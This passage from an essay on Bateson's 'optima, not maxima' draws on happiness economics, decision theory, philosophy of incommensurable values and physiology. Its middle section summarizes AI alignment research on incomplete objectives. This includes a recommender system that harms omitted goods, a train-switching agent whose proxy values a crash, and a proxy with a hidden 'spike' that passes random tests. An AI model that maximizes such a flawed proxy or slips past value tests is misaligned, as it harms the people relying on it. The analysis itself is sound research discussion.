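Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why their results differed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalyzed the phone data and found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 percent of people, whose happiness rose with income up to about 100,000 dollars. They suggested that money does little for the miseries that remain at that point, such as bereavement and depression. For people in the middle, happiness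 kept rising at about the same rate, and among the happiest it rose faster above 100,000 dollars. None of the groups showed a reliable decline.

The differences in happiness between income levels are small. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. In Kahneman and Deaton's earlier survey, a fourfold difference in income had less than a third of the effect of a headache.

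Killingsworth's 2021 study also found one drawback to earning more, since people with higher incomes were more likely to feel short of time. But they also felt more in control of their lives, and that sense of control accounted for about three quarters of the link between income and happiness. In terms of the earlier formula, both *B* and *C* rose with income, but *B* remained larger.

These surveys included few very rich people, so a peak might lie at a higher income. *The Happiness of Millionaires*, by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, noted the same gap in earlier research. Killingsworth tried to fill it in 2024 by comparing his own sample with two groups of wealthy people from older studies, one drawn from the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, the wealthy groups scored close to 6 on a 7-point scale of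 life satisfaction, while people with low incomes scored just above 4. The wealthy groups also scored well above the highest earners in the ordinary sample. This comparison combines separate surveys and covers only life satisfaction, not daily feelings.

None of this proves that money makes people happier. Cheerful people may earn more, or good health may improve both income and happiness. Following the same places over time removes some of these doubts, but not all. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (2026), a study of 33 European countries, found that people's everyday feelings tended to improve as their country's economy grew, but it does not claim that growth was the cause.

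Still, if large amounts of money harmed most people who had them, some sign should have appeared by now. Bateson's narrower worry about people who can never have enough money remains open, because income does not measure how badly a person wants more. Killingsworth himself warned that people who focus too much on money may neglect their relationships and other things that matter to them.

### Why some goods peak and others do not

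The benefit most clearly peaks and then falls for things that act on the body once they are inside it. Having more money, which its owner can leave unspent, is associated with greater happiness over the whole range researchers have observed. Self-control seems to be similar, perhaps because people with a lot of it can choose when to use it. The benefit levels off for some goods, including selenium in the middle of its range, where the body gets rid of the surplus, and income among the least happy people, whose remaining troubles money cannot fix.

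Basketball talent does not fit this explanation so easily. The teams with the most talent won fewer games, even though a coach could leave surplus stars on the bench. Perhaps stars expect to play, and a team that has paid for them feels it has to use them. If so, the team isn't really free to leave the surplus unused, and the same could be true of money for people whose friends and neighbors expect them to spend it.

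The happiness surveys also measure only how money affects the person who has it. A rising income could keep making someone happier while the things he buys damage a forest or fishery that other people depend on.

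## Is an optimum just the maximum of a fuller objective?

Bateson's critics can use the formula for net benefit, *B*(*x*) − *C*(*x*), against him. Anyone who stops where net benefit peaks is still maximizing, but the objective is net benefit instead of the good itself.

### The maximizer's reply

Suppose the value of *x* units of some nutrient is

*V*(*x*) = 10*x* − *x*².

This is the same as 25 − (*x* − 5)², so *V* peaks at 5 units, where it equals 25. Four or six units give 24, and ten units are as bad as none. Bateson would tell the animal to seek the optimum amount, 5 units, rather than the maximum, and a maximizer would give the same advice because *V* is highest there. On this view, "optima, not maxima" means only that *x* was the wrong thing to maximize.

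The reply also applies to Bateson's limits of tolerance. For an animal with many needs, let *V* be 1 if every supply is within its limits and 0 otherwise. Every state within those limits then maximizes *V*. Even a thermostat set to 20 degrees acts roughly as if it were maximizing −(*T* − 20)², where *T* is the room temperature.

Almost any consistent behavior can be described as maximizing something. If a person can rank a list of options from worst to best, an observer can number them in that order, and the person will always choose the available option with the highest number. Economists call such a numbering a utility function. This flexibility makes the reply very hard to refute, but also not very informative. The philosopher Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that an agent with perfectly consistent preferences maximizes some utility function, but that function could be anything.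 An AI system that kills everyone could therefore have perfectly consistent preferences.

Bateson half conceded the point in 1949, when he suggested that the Balinese might be maximizing stability. He also described his imaginary umpire as trying "to maximize the chances against the maximization of any single simple variable". He apparently didn't mind maximizing as long as the quantity was complex enough. If so, his warning is about objectives that leave things out, and AI researchers have since studied such objectives mathematically.

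### What happens to the goods an objective omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several goods and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person always wants more of every good. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one good means less of another. Each good has a minimum level it cannot fall below. The robot's objective rises with every good it includes, and the robot raises it as far as it can.

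If the robot settles into a final state, every good missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. If one were still above that level, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a good the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

Suppose a family has 10 units of land to divide between vegetables, *a*, and flowers, *b*. The garden's value to them is √*a* + √*b*, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. An even split gives the highest value, √5 + √5, or about 4.47. If they maximize vegetables alone, they will plant no flowers, and the garden will be worth √10, or about 3.16.

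The gardener may do some good at first. If the garden starts with 1 unit of vegetables and 9 of flowers, it is worth 1 + 3 = 4. As he digs up flower beds, its value rises to 4.47 at the even split, falls back to 4 when the vegetables reach 9 units, and ends at 3.16. His own score rises the whole time, so he can't tell from it that anything has gone wrong.

Nothing in this garden is toxic in any amount, and the family would always welcome more vegetables. Vegetables are therefore a monotone value, which Bateson said does not exist in biology. There is still a best amount of land for vegetables, because they take up space that flowers could use. The model therefore supports his warning about maximizing single variables, but not his claim that too much of anything is toxic.

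Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also tried a simple model of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The total of all four eventually fell below its starting level, whichever two went into the objective.

Their main theorem gives two requirements for the damage to be unlimited. First, pushing the world ever further in any direction must eventually lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any chosen level. Second, at least one omitted good must have a low enough minimum level.

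An example from Neth shows how much the outcome of maximizing one variable depends on how far the other can fall. Let *x* be happiness and *y* beauty, let the value of the world be *x* + *y*, and suppose limited resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. If beauty cannot fall below 0, a robot that maximizes happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each. Now suppose that beauty can fall to −10, which would be extreme ugliness. The robot gives up ten more units of beauty to gain less than a tenth of a unit of happiness, and the total falls to about −5.7.

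Neth objects that the theorem cannot apply to any world where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although incomplete objectives can clearly do harm there too. He proposes a simpler condition, which holds when some omitted good is above its floor today and any possible world with that good at its floor would be worse than today's. A robot that fully maximizes the incomplete objective will then leave the world worse than it is today. The family with an evenly divided garden meets this condition, because no garden without flowers is worth more than 3.16 to them. Like the theorem, Neth's condition concerns only where maximizing ends and doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

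### When is an approximate objective good enough?

Some imperfect objectives are safe to maximize. Suppose that a proxy *P* differs from the true value *V* by at most *e* for every available option. Let *x* be the option with the highest true value and *y* the option with the highest proxy. Then

*V*(*y*) ≥ *P*(*y*) − *e* ≥ *P*(*x*) − *e* ≥ *V*(*x*) − 2*e*.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because no option has a higher proxy score than *y*. So maximizing the proxy loses at most 2*e*, however powerful the maximizer is. If a hiring test scores applicants out of 100 and is never wrong by more than 3 points, an employer who picks the top scorer hires someone at most 6 points worse than the best applicant.

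The bound doesn't help the family with the garden. The gardener's proxy, √*a*, leaves out √*b*, which can be as large as 3.16, so the bound allows a loss of up to 6.3, more than the best garden is worth.

The bound holds only if the error is small for every option, including options nobody has thought of. A proxy that is right almost everywhere can still be disastrous. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two trains approach a junction and an AI agent controls two switches, with four possible settings. People value these settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three settings but values the crash at 1 will crash the trains. Twenty switches would have more than a million settings, and a single mistake of this kind would be enough to cause a crash.

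Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for worlds that vary continuously. Suppose engineers test an agent's values on randomly chosen states of the world and require it to agree closely with people almost every time. However strict the test, some set of values will pass it and still lead a powerful enough agent to the worst possible state. They prove this by adding a narrow spike to the agent's values at that state. Random tests will almost never land on the spike, but an agent looking for the highest value will eventually find it.

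Listing every good is not enough either, because the agent may weigh them wrongly. A gardener who counts vegetables three times as heavily as flowers maximizes 3√*a* + √*b*. He plants 9 units of vegetables and 1 of flowers, and the garden is worth 4, a modest loss. If he counts vegetables a hundred times as heavily, the garden's value drops to 3.19, almost as low as if he had ignored flowers.

These proofs show that disastrous proxies exist, but not that they are likely. Cross and colleagues admit that the proxy with the spike isn't very natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people.

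The mathematics also partly supports the maximizer, because all these losses are measured against a true value function, and a robot that maximized that function would cause none of them. A defender of Bateson can resist the reply only by showing that people cannot use the true function or that it does not exist.

### Objectives nobody can write down

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare the designers of AI systems to people who write contracts. Contracts are routinely incomplete because the people writing them make mistakes, courts cannot enforce every term, and thinking through everything that might happen takes too much effort. Neth describes a similar problem for anyone who wants to maximize: an objective broad enough to include everything people care about is too complicated to write down. Advice to maximize that fuller objective is then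 correct, but people cannot follow it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the objective in stages. At each stage, the person gives the robot an objective made up of the goods that currently add the most and the least value per unit of resource, and the robot holds everything else constant. When the garden has 1 unit of vegetables and 9 of flowers, a little more land for vegetables adds about three times as much value as the same land under flowers. The gardener should keep shifting land to vegetables until extra land adds the same value under either crop, which happens at the even split. Under the model's assumptions, this method always leads to the best state. Similarly, the resident resets Bateson's thermostat as their sense of cold changes.

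Neth replies that this method requires people to measure things that were already too hard to measure. He prefers the cruder rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse. But the harm may appear only after a delay, and its cause may be hard to identify.

Bateson's limits of tolerance need less information than a full objective. The family may not know how to compare flowers with vegetables but be sure that they want at least 3 units of flowers. If they tell the gardener to keep that much and plant as many vegetables as he can, he plants 7 units, and the garden is worth 4.38, nearly as much as the best one. A mathematician would call this a maximum subject to a constraint, so it does not refute the maximizer. But the family can give this instruction without knowing enough to tell the gardener to maximize √*a* + √*b*.

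Limits have their own weaknesses. The family has to know that flowers matter, and a rule about flowers will not protect a hedge that nobody thought to mention. An agent may also go to extremes to make sure it stays within a limit.

### Values that do not fit on one scale

Perhaps people cannot write down the full objective because it does not exist. Bateson came close to this idea in 1949, when he said that calcium cannot replace vitamins. But needs that cannot replace each other can still fit into one value function, such as the one above, which equals 1 only when every supply is within its limits. The economist Sen also warns in *Reason and Justice* (2016) against confusing the lack of a common unit with an inability to rank things. Someone who loves bananas and hates apples can choose between them without measuring both in the same unit.

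In the harder cases, a person cannot rank the options even after careful thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not seem exactly equal either. If they were equal, a slightly better legal career, perhaps with a higher salary, would be better than the musical one, and it does not seem to be.

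No value function can match these judgments. If neither original career is better, they must have the same value, say 70. The improved legal career is better than the original, so it must be worth more than 70. But then it is also worth more than the musical career, which contradicts the third judgment.

Philosophers disagree about what such cases show. Some think that one career is better but people don't know which. If so, the value function exists, but nobody can write it down. Others, including John Broome, think that "better" is vague in the way that "bald" is, with borderline cases that more information wouldn't settle. There would then be several possible value functions and no fact about which is right. Ruth Chang argues that the careers are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. If she is right, even a person who knew everything about both careers could not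 give each a single number without distorting their value.

Chang supports her view by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, and ends with one clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart can be compared with that last sculptor, and she thinks such small steps cannot turn a possible comparison into an impossible one. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable, even though neither is more creative and they are not equally creative. Her critics have challenged this argument, and the dispute is unresolved.

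People can still choose sensibly without a complete ranking. Sen imagines a man named Ashraf who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people somewhere else, but cannot do both. Even after thinking as hard as he can, Ashraf may be unable to rank the two, but he can see that either is better than letting both attacks happen, and he can reasonably choose either. Sen calls an option "maximal" if no other is better and "optimal" if it is at least as good as every other. Both interventions are maximal, but neither is optimal. This reverses Bateson's slogan, because people in Ashraf's position have to accept a maximal option when no optimal one exists.

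The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a more radical claim by Raz about friendship and marriage. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks this refusal to weigh companionship against money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. If so, anyone who put both on one scale would lose the companionship they were trying to measure. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

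The maximizer has a good answer, because people without a complete ranking can make themselves worse off one reasonable step at a time. The musician might switch to a slightly worse legal career than the one she turned down, and then to a slightly worse musical career than the one she left. Neither switch is to a career worse than the one she has at the time, but she ends up with a worse one than she started with. She might even pay to get her first job back. Broome replies that in choosing music over law she also rejected every worse legal career, and should stick to that unless she disowns her first choice. In Chang's view, committing herself to music gives her new reasons to stay with it. On both views she has to take account of her earlier choices, which someone with a complete ranking would not have to do.

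The dispute also matters for the design of AI agents. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents that optimize several objectives at once cannot recognize when options are incommensurable. According to Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang wants AI systems to learn to recognize hard choices and hand them to people.

### Does a forest have an objective?

Bateson also said that a redwood forest works toward optima, but it is unclear whose optimum he meant, since nobody sets a target for a wild forest the way someone sets a thermostat.

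Natural selection gives individual organisms something like the objective of leaving surviving offspring. The British ornithologist David Lack used this idea to explain why birds do not lay as many eggs as they can. Suppose each chick in a brood of *x* survives with probability 1 − *x*/10, because more chicks have to share the same food. The average number of survivors is *x*(1 − *x*/10), which is one tenth of the *V*(*x*) above. Five eggs produce 2.5 survivors and eight produce only 1.6, so a bird that lays a moderate clutch of five is maximizing its surviving offspring.

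When researchers later added eggs to nests, they often found that the parents could raise more chicks than they normally did. One explanation was that large broods exhaust the parents and reduce the number of young they raise in later years, so the real objective was offspring over a lifetime. This explanation may well be right, but it also shows how easily a biologist can save the idea of an optimum by changing the objective. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained about this habit in 1979 and argued that some traits are by-products of others. John Maynard Smith defended optimality models, arguing that biologists use them to test specific ideas about benefits and drawbacks, not to prove that nature optimizes.

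Finding an objective for a whole group is much harder. In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards proposed that animals limit their breeding to keep the population from running out of food. George Williams and other biologists replied that an animal that ignored the limit would leave more descendants, so the restraint would disappear. Selection between groups can favor restraint if restrained groups survive or multiply fast enough to offset this advantage, and biologists still argue about how often that happens. A forest is a poor candidate for this kind of selection because forests do not usually produce offspring forests that inherit their makeup.

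Trees show how a group can end up with a result that suits none of its members. Suppose two neighboring trees share 10 units of light. Trees of equal height get 5 units each, but a tall tree next to a short one gets 9. A tall tree uses 3 units of energy to grow the extra wood.

| | Neighbor short | Neighbor tall |
|---|---|---|
| **Tree stays short** | 5 | 1 |
| **Tree grows tall** | 6 | 2 |

Each number is the energy a tree has left after growing its wood. Each tree does better by growing tall, whatever its neighbor does. But if both grow tall, each ends up with 2 units instead of the 5 it would have if both stayed short. This outcome is stable because neither tree can gain by changing its height while the other stays tall, yet it leaves the two trees with less total energy than any other outcome.

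A mathematician could invent a function that peaks at the height the trees in this forest have reached, just as one could say that a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl maximizes its lowness. Such a function describes where the system comes to rest. It doesn't show that this state is ideal or good for anyone, since a desert can be as stable as a forest.

Bateson was probably right that a redwood forest doesn't maximize any single variable. But he had no good reason to say that it seeks an optimum instead, and there is no better reason to say that it seeks the maximum of something more complicated. People can have objectives for a forest, such as timber or wildlife, but those aren't the forest's own objectives.

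The maximizer is right about Bateson's first claim. If calcium or oxygen has a best amount, then some measure of the animal's health peaks at that amount, and Bateson's slogan adds only a warning not to confuse the supply of a substance with the animal's health. The warning is more useful when nobody can write down the full objective, because people can often set limits without knowing how to trade one good against another. If Raz and Chang are right, some choices have no full objective, although Bateson never argued for this.

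His second claim, about flexibility, is harder to reduce to maximizing a fuller objective. The maximizer can add flexibility to the objective as one more good, and economists do price it, as option value. But someone first has to notice that the system is losing flexibility and estimate what it will be worth in an emergency that has not yet happened.

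## How does pushing one variable use up flexibility?

In two papers, Bateson described how a system loses flexibility. *The Role of Somatic Change in Evolution* (1963) is about the adjustments an animal's body can make within its lifetime. In 1970 he extended the argument to cities and civilizations in a paper for a conference with New York City's planners.

### The states that remain

In the 1963 paper, Bateson asked whether a species could go on acquiring useful mutations forever. He imagined an ancestor of the giraffe born with a gene for a long neck. The neck helps it reach leaves, but its heart has to pump blood higher, and its reflexes and ways of dodging predators have to change. The animal's body has to make these changes as it grows, because the gene doesn't supply them. It can do so only if earlier mutations and present hardships have left it enough flexibility.

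Bateson pictured the body as having a finite set of possible living states. Each demand, whether it comes from a mutation or from the environment, rules out the states that don't fit it. Suppose an animal has 1,000 possible states and can live through a cold winter in 500 of them. A shortage of food also allows half the states, and so does an infection. If the three demands are independent, so that each one halves whatever the others have left, the animal ends up with

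1,000 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 125 states.

Two demands may also require opposite responses. Blood vessels in the skin open in hot weather to let heat out, but close after heavy bleeding to save blood for the vital organs. If no state satisfies both demands, the animal dies, although it could have survived either one alone. Even improvements make some states unavailable. Bateson pointed out that a better diet rules out stunted growth, which might have helped the animal cope with some other hardship.

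Bateson called this pattern multiplicative, but the fractions of states allowed by each demand multiply only when the demands are independent. Two demands that each allow 500 of the 1,000 states may allow the same 500, in which case the second removes no more states. Their overlap can be any number from 0 to 500, and it is 250 if they are independent. Bateson's picture shows that a further demand never adds to the available states, but how quickly they run out depends on which demands occur together.

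### Do stresses multiply?

Bateson admitted he knew of no evidence for the multiplicative pattern. He thought scientists knew very little even about the more basic idea that an organism coping with one stress is less able to cope with another. Since then, biologists have run many experiments on combined stresses, usually comparing the result with a simple prediction. *Concurrent anthropogenic stressors affect plant–soil systems with different plant diversity levels* uses three such predictions. The additive one sums the separate effects, the multiplicative one applies the proportional changes one after another, and the "dominative" one assumes the strongest stress overrides the rest.

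*Effects of Biodiversity Loss on Freshwater Ecosystem Functions* found that the combined effects of stresses in fresh water mostly matched the multiplicative prediction. In about 14 percent of the relationships it examined, the combined effect was weaker than predicted. Earlier reviews often found mismatches in 50 to 80 percent of cases. However, they relied on significance tests, which depend heavily on sample size, and seldom reported how large the mismatches were.

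These results seem to support Bateson, but the two kinds of multiplication are different. Suppose that heat alone kills 20 of 100 water fleas, and salt alone also kills 20 of 100. If the stresses do not interact, 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64 fleas should survive both. *Tipping point arises earlier under a multiple-stressor scenario* uses this rule as its baseline in a study of extra nutrients and salt water. Under the rule, a flea that survived the heat is as likely to survive the salt as a flea that was never hot, so coping with the heat has used up none of the flexibility it needs to cope with the salt.

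If heat used up some of each flea's capacity to adjust, fewer than 64 should survive. Bateson's theory therefore predicts results worse than the multiplicative baseline, and the freshwater study mostly did not find them. This is only weak evidence against him, because heat may kill the weakest fleas first and leave a hardier group to face the salt, which would hide the lost capacity. The freshwater study also measured the functioning of whole communities, in which one species can take over the work of another that has stopped.

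### Slower changes that free the faster ones

Bodies can regain some of the flexibility they lose. Bateson's example was a man who goes from sea level to 10,000 feet. At first he pants and his heart races. He can survive like this, but he has little room left to breathe faster if he has to run or falls ill. If he stays, slower changes adapt his body to the altitude, and in Bateson's account the panting stops, so he can pant again when another emergency requires it.

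Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) describes a similar sequence after a severe hemorrhage. Blood vessels in the limbs tighten at once, and the bone marrow then replaces the lost red cells.

Bateson simplified the physiology of altitude. People who have acclimatized still breathe more than they did at sea level, and at rest they often breathe more after several days than they did on arrival. Much of their relief comes from slower changes that restore some room to adjust. The kidneys correct the blood chemistry that heavy breathing upsets, and extra red cells allow each heartbeat to deliver more oxygen.

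Changes like acclimatization are also harder to undo. The panting man recovers as soon as he comes down the mountain, while the acclimatized man adjusts slowly and may feel unwell. Bateson saw the same trade-off in habits. A person facing a new problem has to experiment or think, but once she has a habit that works, she can save her thinking for other problems. In the 1970 paper, Bateson added that people stop examining the ideas they use habitually, so if circumstances change, she may be slow to question a habit that no longer works.

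If the long-necked giraffe's descendants also acquired a gene for a big heart, their bodies would no longer have to enlarge the heart by constant adjustment. Bateson thought evolution would stop without such mutations, because each new demand would use up more of the body's flexibility and nothing would restore it. The British biologist C. H. Waddington had already bred fruit flies that inherited a trait their ancestors developed only in response to their environment.

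Bateson noted that Waddington's fly experiment does not show that inheriting a trait saves flexibility, because the experimenter chose which flies would breed. He suggested putting a population under two stresses, one that would make the animals develop the trait and another that would kill many of them. If inheriting the trait saves flexibility, the animals that inherited it should survive the second stress more often than those that had to develop it.

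### A variable near its limit

Bateson met with planners from Mayor John Lindsay's office at the five-day New York conference in October 1970. The magazine *Radical Software* published his paper in 1971 as *Restructuring the Ecology of a Great City*. A revised version, *Ecology and Flexibility in Urban Civilization*, appeared in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* in 1972.

Bateson used the slang phrase "up tight" to describe a system that has to keep a variable close to its upper or lower limit. The system loses flexibility in that variable, and the loss spreads to the variables linked to it.

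Suppose the operators of a dam have to release 21 units of water a day through three channels. Each channel dries out below 2 units and floods above 12. If the first channel carries 7 units, the middle of its range, the operators can divide the remaining 14 between the other two in 11 ways, counting whole units. If it carries 12, they can divide the remaining 9 in only 6 ways. They also have only 6 ways if it carries 2. If crops along the other two channels need at least 5 units each, the operators can supply both with the first channel at 7 but not at 12.

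They may be able to solve the problem by reducing the flow in the first channel. But if a mill owner has built a bigger mill to use the full flow, and his workers have taken out mortgages based on their wages, reducing it will hurt people. Keeping a variable near its limit takes away options for as long as it stays there. Once people depend on the high value, those options are much harder to get back. Bateson did not clearly separate these two ways of losing flexibility.

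Bateson's remark about the danger of maximizing single variables is the closest link between his two claims, but the 1971 version of the paper does not contain it, so he seems to have added it later. He did not explain the remark, but the dam example suggests an explanation. An operator who wants as much water as possible in the first channel will always set it at 12, because that goal gives him no reason to stop at 7.

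Bateson thought that a badly strained system would accept only changes that moved the limit its tight variable had nearly reached. An overpopulated society, in his example, looks for more food, roads and houses. These make overpopulation more comfortable, and he expected them to cause deeper ecological damage later. However, the growth rate of the world's population has fallen by more than half since its peak of about 2 percent a year in the late 1960s, mainly because people chose to have fewer children. More food and better living conditions did not keep growth going in the way Bateson feared.

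### Lines and patterns

Bateson compared flexibility to the free lines in a telephone exchange. The exchange has no flexibility left when so many lines are busy that one more call would probably jam it, and it has the most flexibility when nobody is calling. He added that a budget of flexibility shrinks by fractions, whereas a budget of money shrinks by subtraction.

The telephone exchange does not fit this remark very well. If 90 of its 100 lines are busy, the next call reduces the number of free lines from 10 to 9. In 1963 Bateson had said that a budget is additive when its units are interchangeable and independent, like dollars or calories. Any free line serves a caller equally well, so by that test the exchange has an additive budget.

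Both descriptions can be correct. Each of the 10 free lines may later be busy or idle, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. A new call commits one line and cuts the number of patterns to 512. The budget therefore halves with each call if we count patterns, and falls by one if we count lines. The base-2 logarithm of the number of patterns gives the number of free lines. Bateson was partly aware of this, since he compared the mathematics of flexibility to information theory, which uses logarithms in the same way.

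The more important difference from money is that demands on flexibility can conflict. The animal with 1,000 states has about as much choice as an exchange with 10 free lines, and a demand that rules out half the states uses up the equivalent of one line. Two such demands can leave the animal with many states, but they leave none if they require opposite adjustments, whereas someone with ten dollars can always make two one-dollar purchases.

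### What must the acrobat keep free?

Bateson thought that where a system has flexibility matters as much as how much it has. An acrobat on a high wire stays up by moving his arms, and he falls if someone ties them. Bateson thought American society was distributing its flexibility badly. Lawmakers found it easy to regulate the superficial details of behavior and hard to protect basic principles. Each new law therefore restricted minor behavior, like tying the acrobat's arms, but left the basic principles unprotected, like leaving him free to fall.

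Bateson supported this idea with Ashby's *Design for a Brain* and his 1945 paper *The Effect of Controls on Stability*, the source of Bateson's imaginary village council. According to Bateson, Ashby had shown that rapidly changing variables keep slow ones steady, and that holding the rapid ones fixed "must have a disturbing effect" on the slow ones.

The result in *Design for a Brain*, which cites the 1945 paper, is weaker. Ashby wrote that fixing one variable of a stable system *may* make the rest unstable. His example has three linked variables. If *x*, *y* and *z* are their distances from their resting values, they change at these rates:

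d*x*/d*t* = 6*x* + 5*y* − 10*z*

d*y*/d*t* = −4*x* − 3*y* − *z*

d*z*/d*t* = 4*x* + 2*y* − 6*z*.

Left alone, the system returns to rest after a disturbance. But if we hold *z* at 0, and *x* starts 1 unit too high and *y* 1 unit too low, then *x* at first rises at a rate of 6 − 5 = 1 and *y* falls at the same rate. Both errors keep growing, by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time.

If *x* is held at 0 instead, *y* and *z* still return to rest. If *y* is held at 0, *x* and *z* swing back and forth forever, but the swings don't grow. Whether fixing a variable makes the system unstable therefore depends on which variable is fixed. Ashby's example has nothing to do with how quickly a variable normally changes.

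Bateson's "must" is correct if the system corrected disturbances by moving the variable that is now fixed, and nothing else can replace those movements. The acrobat meets this condition because the example is described that way. For a real system, someone has to find out by experiment whether the condition holds.

### Rats without a pressure reflex

One such experiment concerns blood pressure. Sensors in the large arteries send signals about the pressure to the brain, which keeps it steady by speeding up or slowing down the heart and tightening or relaxing the blood vessels. *Patterns of cardiovascular variability after long-term sino-aortic denervation in unanesthetized adult rats* (Radaelli, Mancia and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 normal rats with 10 whose nerves from these sensors had been cut.

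| | Normal rats | One day after surgery | Seven months after surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average blood pressure (mmHg) | 95 | 95 | 87 |
| Variance of blood pressure (mmHg²) | 12 | 59 | 64 |
| Variance of time between heartbeats (ms²) | 24 | 8 | 71 |

On the first day the rats looked like the acrobat with tied arms. Their heart rate varied much less than normal, and their blood pressure varied about five times as much. But their average pressure was normal, and after seven months it still did not differ reliably from that of the other rats. The reflex kept the pressure steady from moment to moment, while something else maintained its long-term level.

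Bateson allowed for this in 1963, when he wrote that several independent circuits may control the same variable and that such alternatives can be worth having if they don't interfere with one another. His later image of the acrobat doesn't include them.

After seven months the heart rate varied about three times as much as normal, but this did not steady the blood pressure. In the slow swings that made up most of the variation, the rats' hearts sped up when their pressure rose, which is the opposite of a correction. A variable that moves freely thus gives the system useful flexibility only if its movements respond to the right signal. *Beyond canonical homeostasis* adds that large, irregular variation is normal for many processes in healthy animals, and the swings in such a process need not be protecting anything.

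*Physical Exercise Performance in Temperate and Warm Environments* reports that rats without the reflex had normal resting pressure on average, but it was about three times as variable as in other rats, and they performed worse in exercise. Aging has a similar effect in people. According to *Haemodynamic Vulnerability*, steady blood pressure depends on quick, reversible responses to events like standing up, eating a meal or losing fluid, and aging weakens almost every part of the system that produces them. A doctor who measures an older patient's blood pressure at rest may find nothing wrong.

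The loss seems to spread unevenly through the body. *Network dynamical stability analysis reveals key "mallostatic" natural variables that erode homeostasis* (Pridham and Rutenberg, 2023) models aging in mice and humans as a network in which a change in one biological measurement affects others. It combines the measurements into independent variables, most of which stayed close to equilibrium throughout life, while only a few drifted steadily with age.

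### Slack that disappears

Bateson warned the planners that people and institutions tend to use up any flexibility they are given. A family that gets a raise may take on a larger mortgage and, after a few years, have no more money to spare than before. He blamed the parts of society whose growth causes more growth, and said that these had to be controlled in the end.

The planner therefore had to create flexibility and then stop people from expanding into it. Bateson accepted that his recommendations on this point "must be tyrannical". He also listed famine and epidemics among the age-old correctives for overpopulation that modern societies refuse to bear. He did not say that planners should allow famines, but he gave no rule for deciding who may use the flexibility. People without enough food or housing have good reason to object to a planner keeping resources in reserve.

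Bateson thought that a variable also loses flexibility if it stays in the middle of its range too long, because other variables adjust to its usual value and make it hard to move. For example, a street that has been quiet for years fills with parked cars, and the city can no longer run a bus down it. To keep a variable flexible, people have to use its range or stop other variables from encroaching on it. He suggested that encouraging citizens to exercise their freedoms might work better than prohibiting every encroachment.

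Bateson's bodily example was physical exercise, which briefly pushes many variables to extreme values. *Activity-Dependent Neuroplastic Changes in Autonomic Circuitry Modulating Cardiovascular Control* provides some evidence for this. Rats that trained on a treadmill developed a stronger pressure reflex than untrained rats. Their hearts slowed by 2.56 beats a minute for each unit rise in pressure, compared with 1.77 in the untrained rats. Training did not restore the reflex in rats without the sensor nerves, but they still learned to run faster.

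Exercise also shows that Bateson's advice to keep most variables near the middle doesn't rule out brief extremes. A runner's heart rate rises close to its maximum and comes back down, and over time this expands what her body can do. The danger comes from keeping a variable at an extreme, or from being unable to bring it back.

### Flexibility for what?

In his 1971 text, Bateson warned, "Flexibility is not an absolute value to be pursued for its own sake". The better-known version does not include this warning. An idle telephone exchange has the greatest possible flexibility, but it carries no calls. Bateson called flexibility a necessary condition for keeping other things stable, as when an acrobat moves his arms to keep his place on the wire.

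Bateson gave this warning while discussing *The Uses of Disorder* (1970), in which the sociologist Richard Sennett argued that people mature through contact and conflict in mixed, untidy neighborhoods. Bateson agreed that people need to exercise some of their flexibility, but he suspected that Sennett went too far, because not every variable should be flexible. He also complained that Sennett never said exactly what order the disorder was supposed to preserve.

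Bateson had the opposite complaint about the architect Christopher Alexander, who had designed an Indian village for 600 people. Alexander took the villagers' culture as given and fitted the buildings to it. Bateson observed that such a village would perpetuate the culture, including any nonsense in it.

Bateson then asked, "flexibility for what?" He answered that a society should above all protect the processes by which it passes on its culture, which he located in the family, the school and the church. Everything else should be flexible enough to keep them going. He compared these processes to the cells that carry an animal's heredity, which have to stay more stable than the rest of its body.

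The theory of flexibility doesn't determine which variables should change and which should stay steady, and any answer is tentative. A reformer might think that schools should change and that a river or a constitution should stay the same. As in Ashby's account of regulation, somebody has to decide what is essential before anyone can say which variables should move. That decision also affects who bears the burden of adjusting. A company can keep its profits steady by changing its workers' hours every week. This gives the company a flexible supply of labor but makes it hard for the workers to plan the rest of their lives.

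### The price of keeping an option

Economists can calculate what flexibility is worth. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a decision-maker who expects to learn more later should give extra weight to choices he can reverse.

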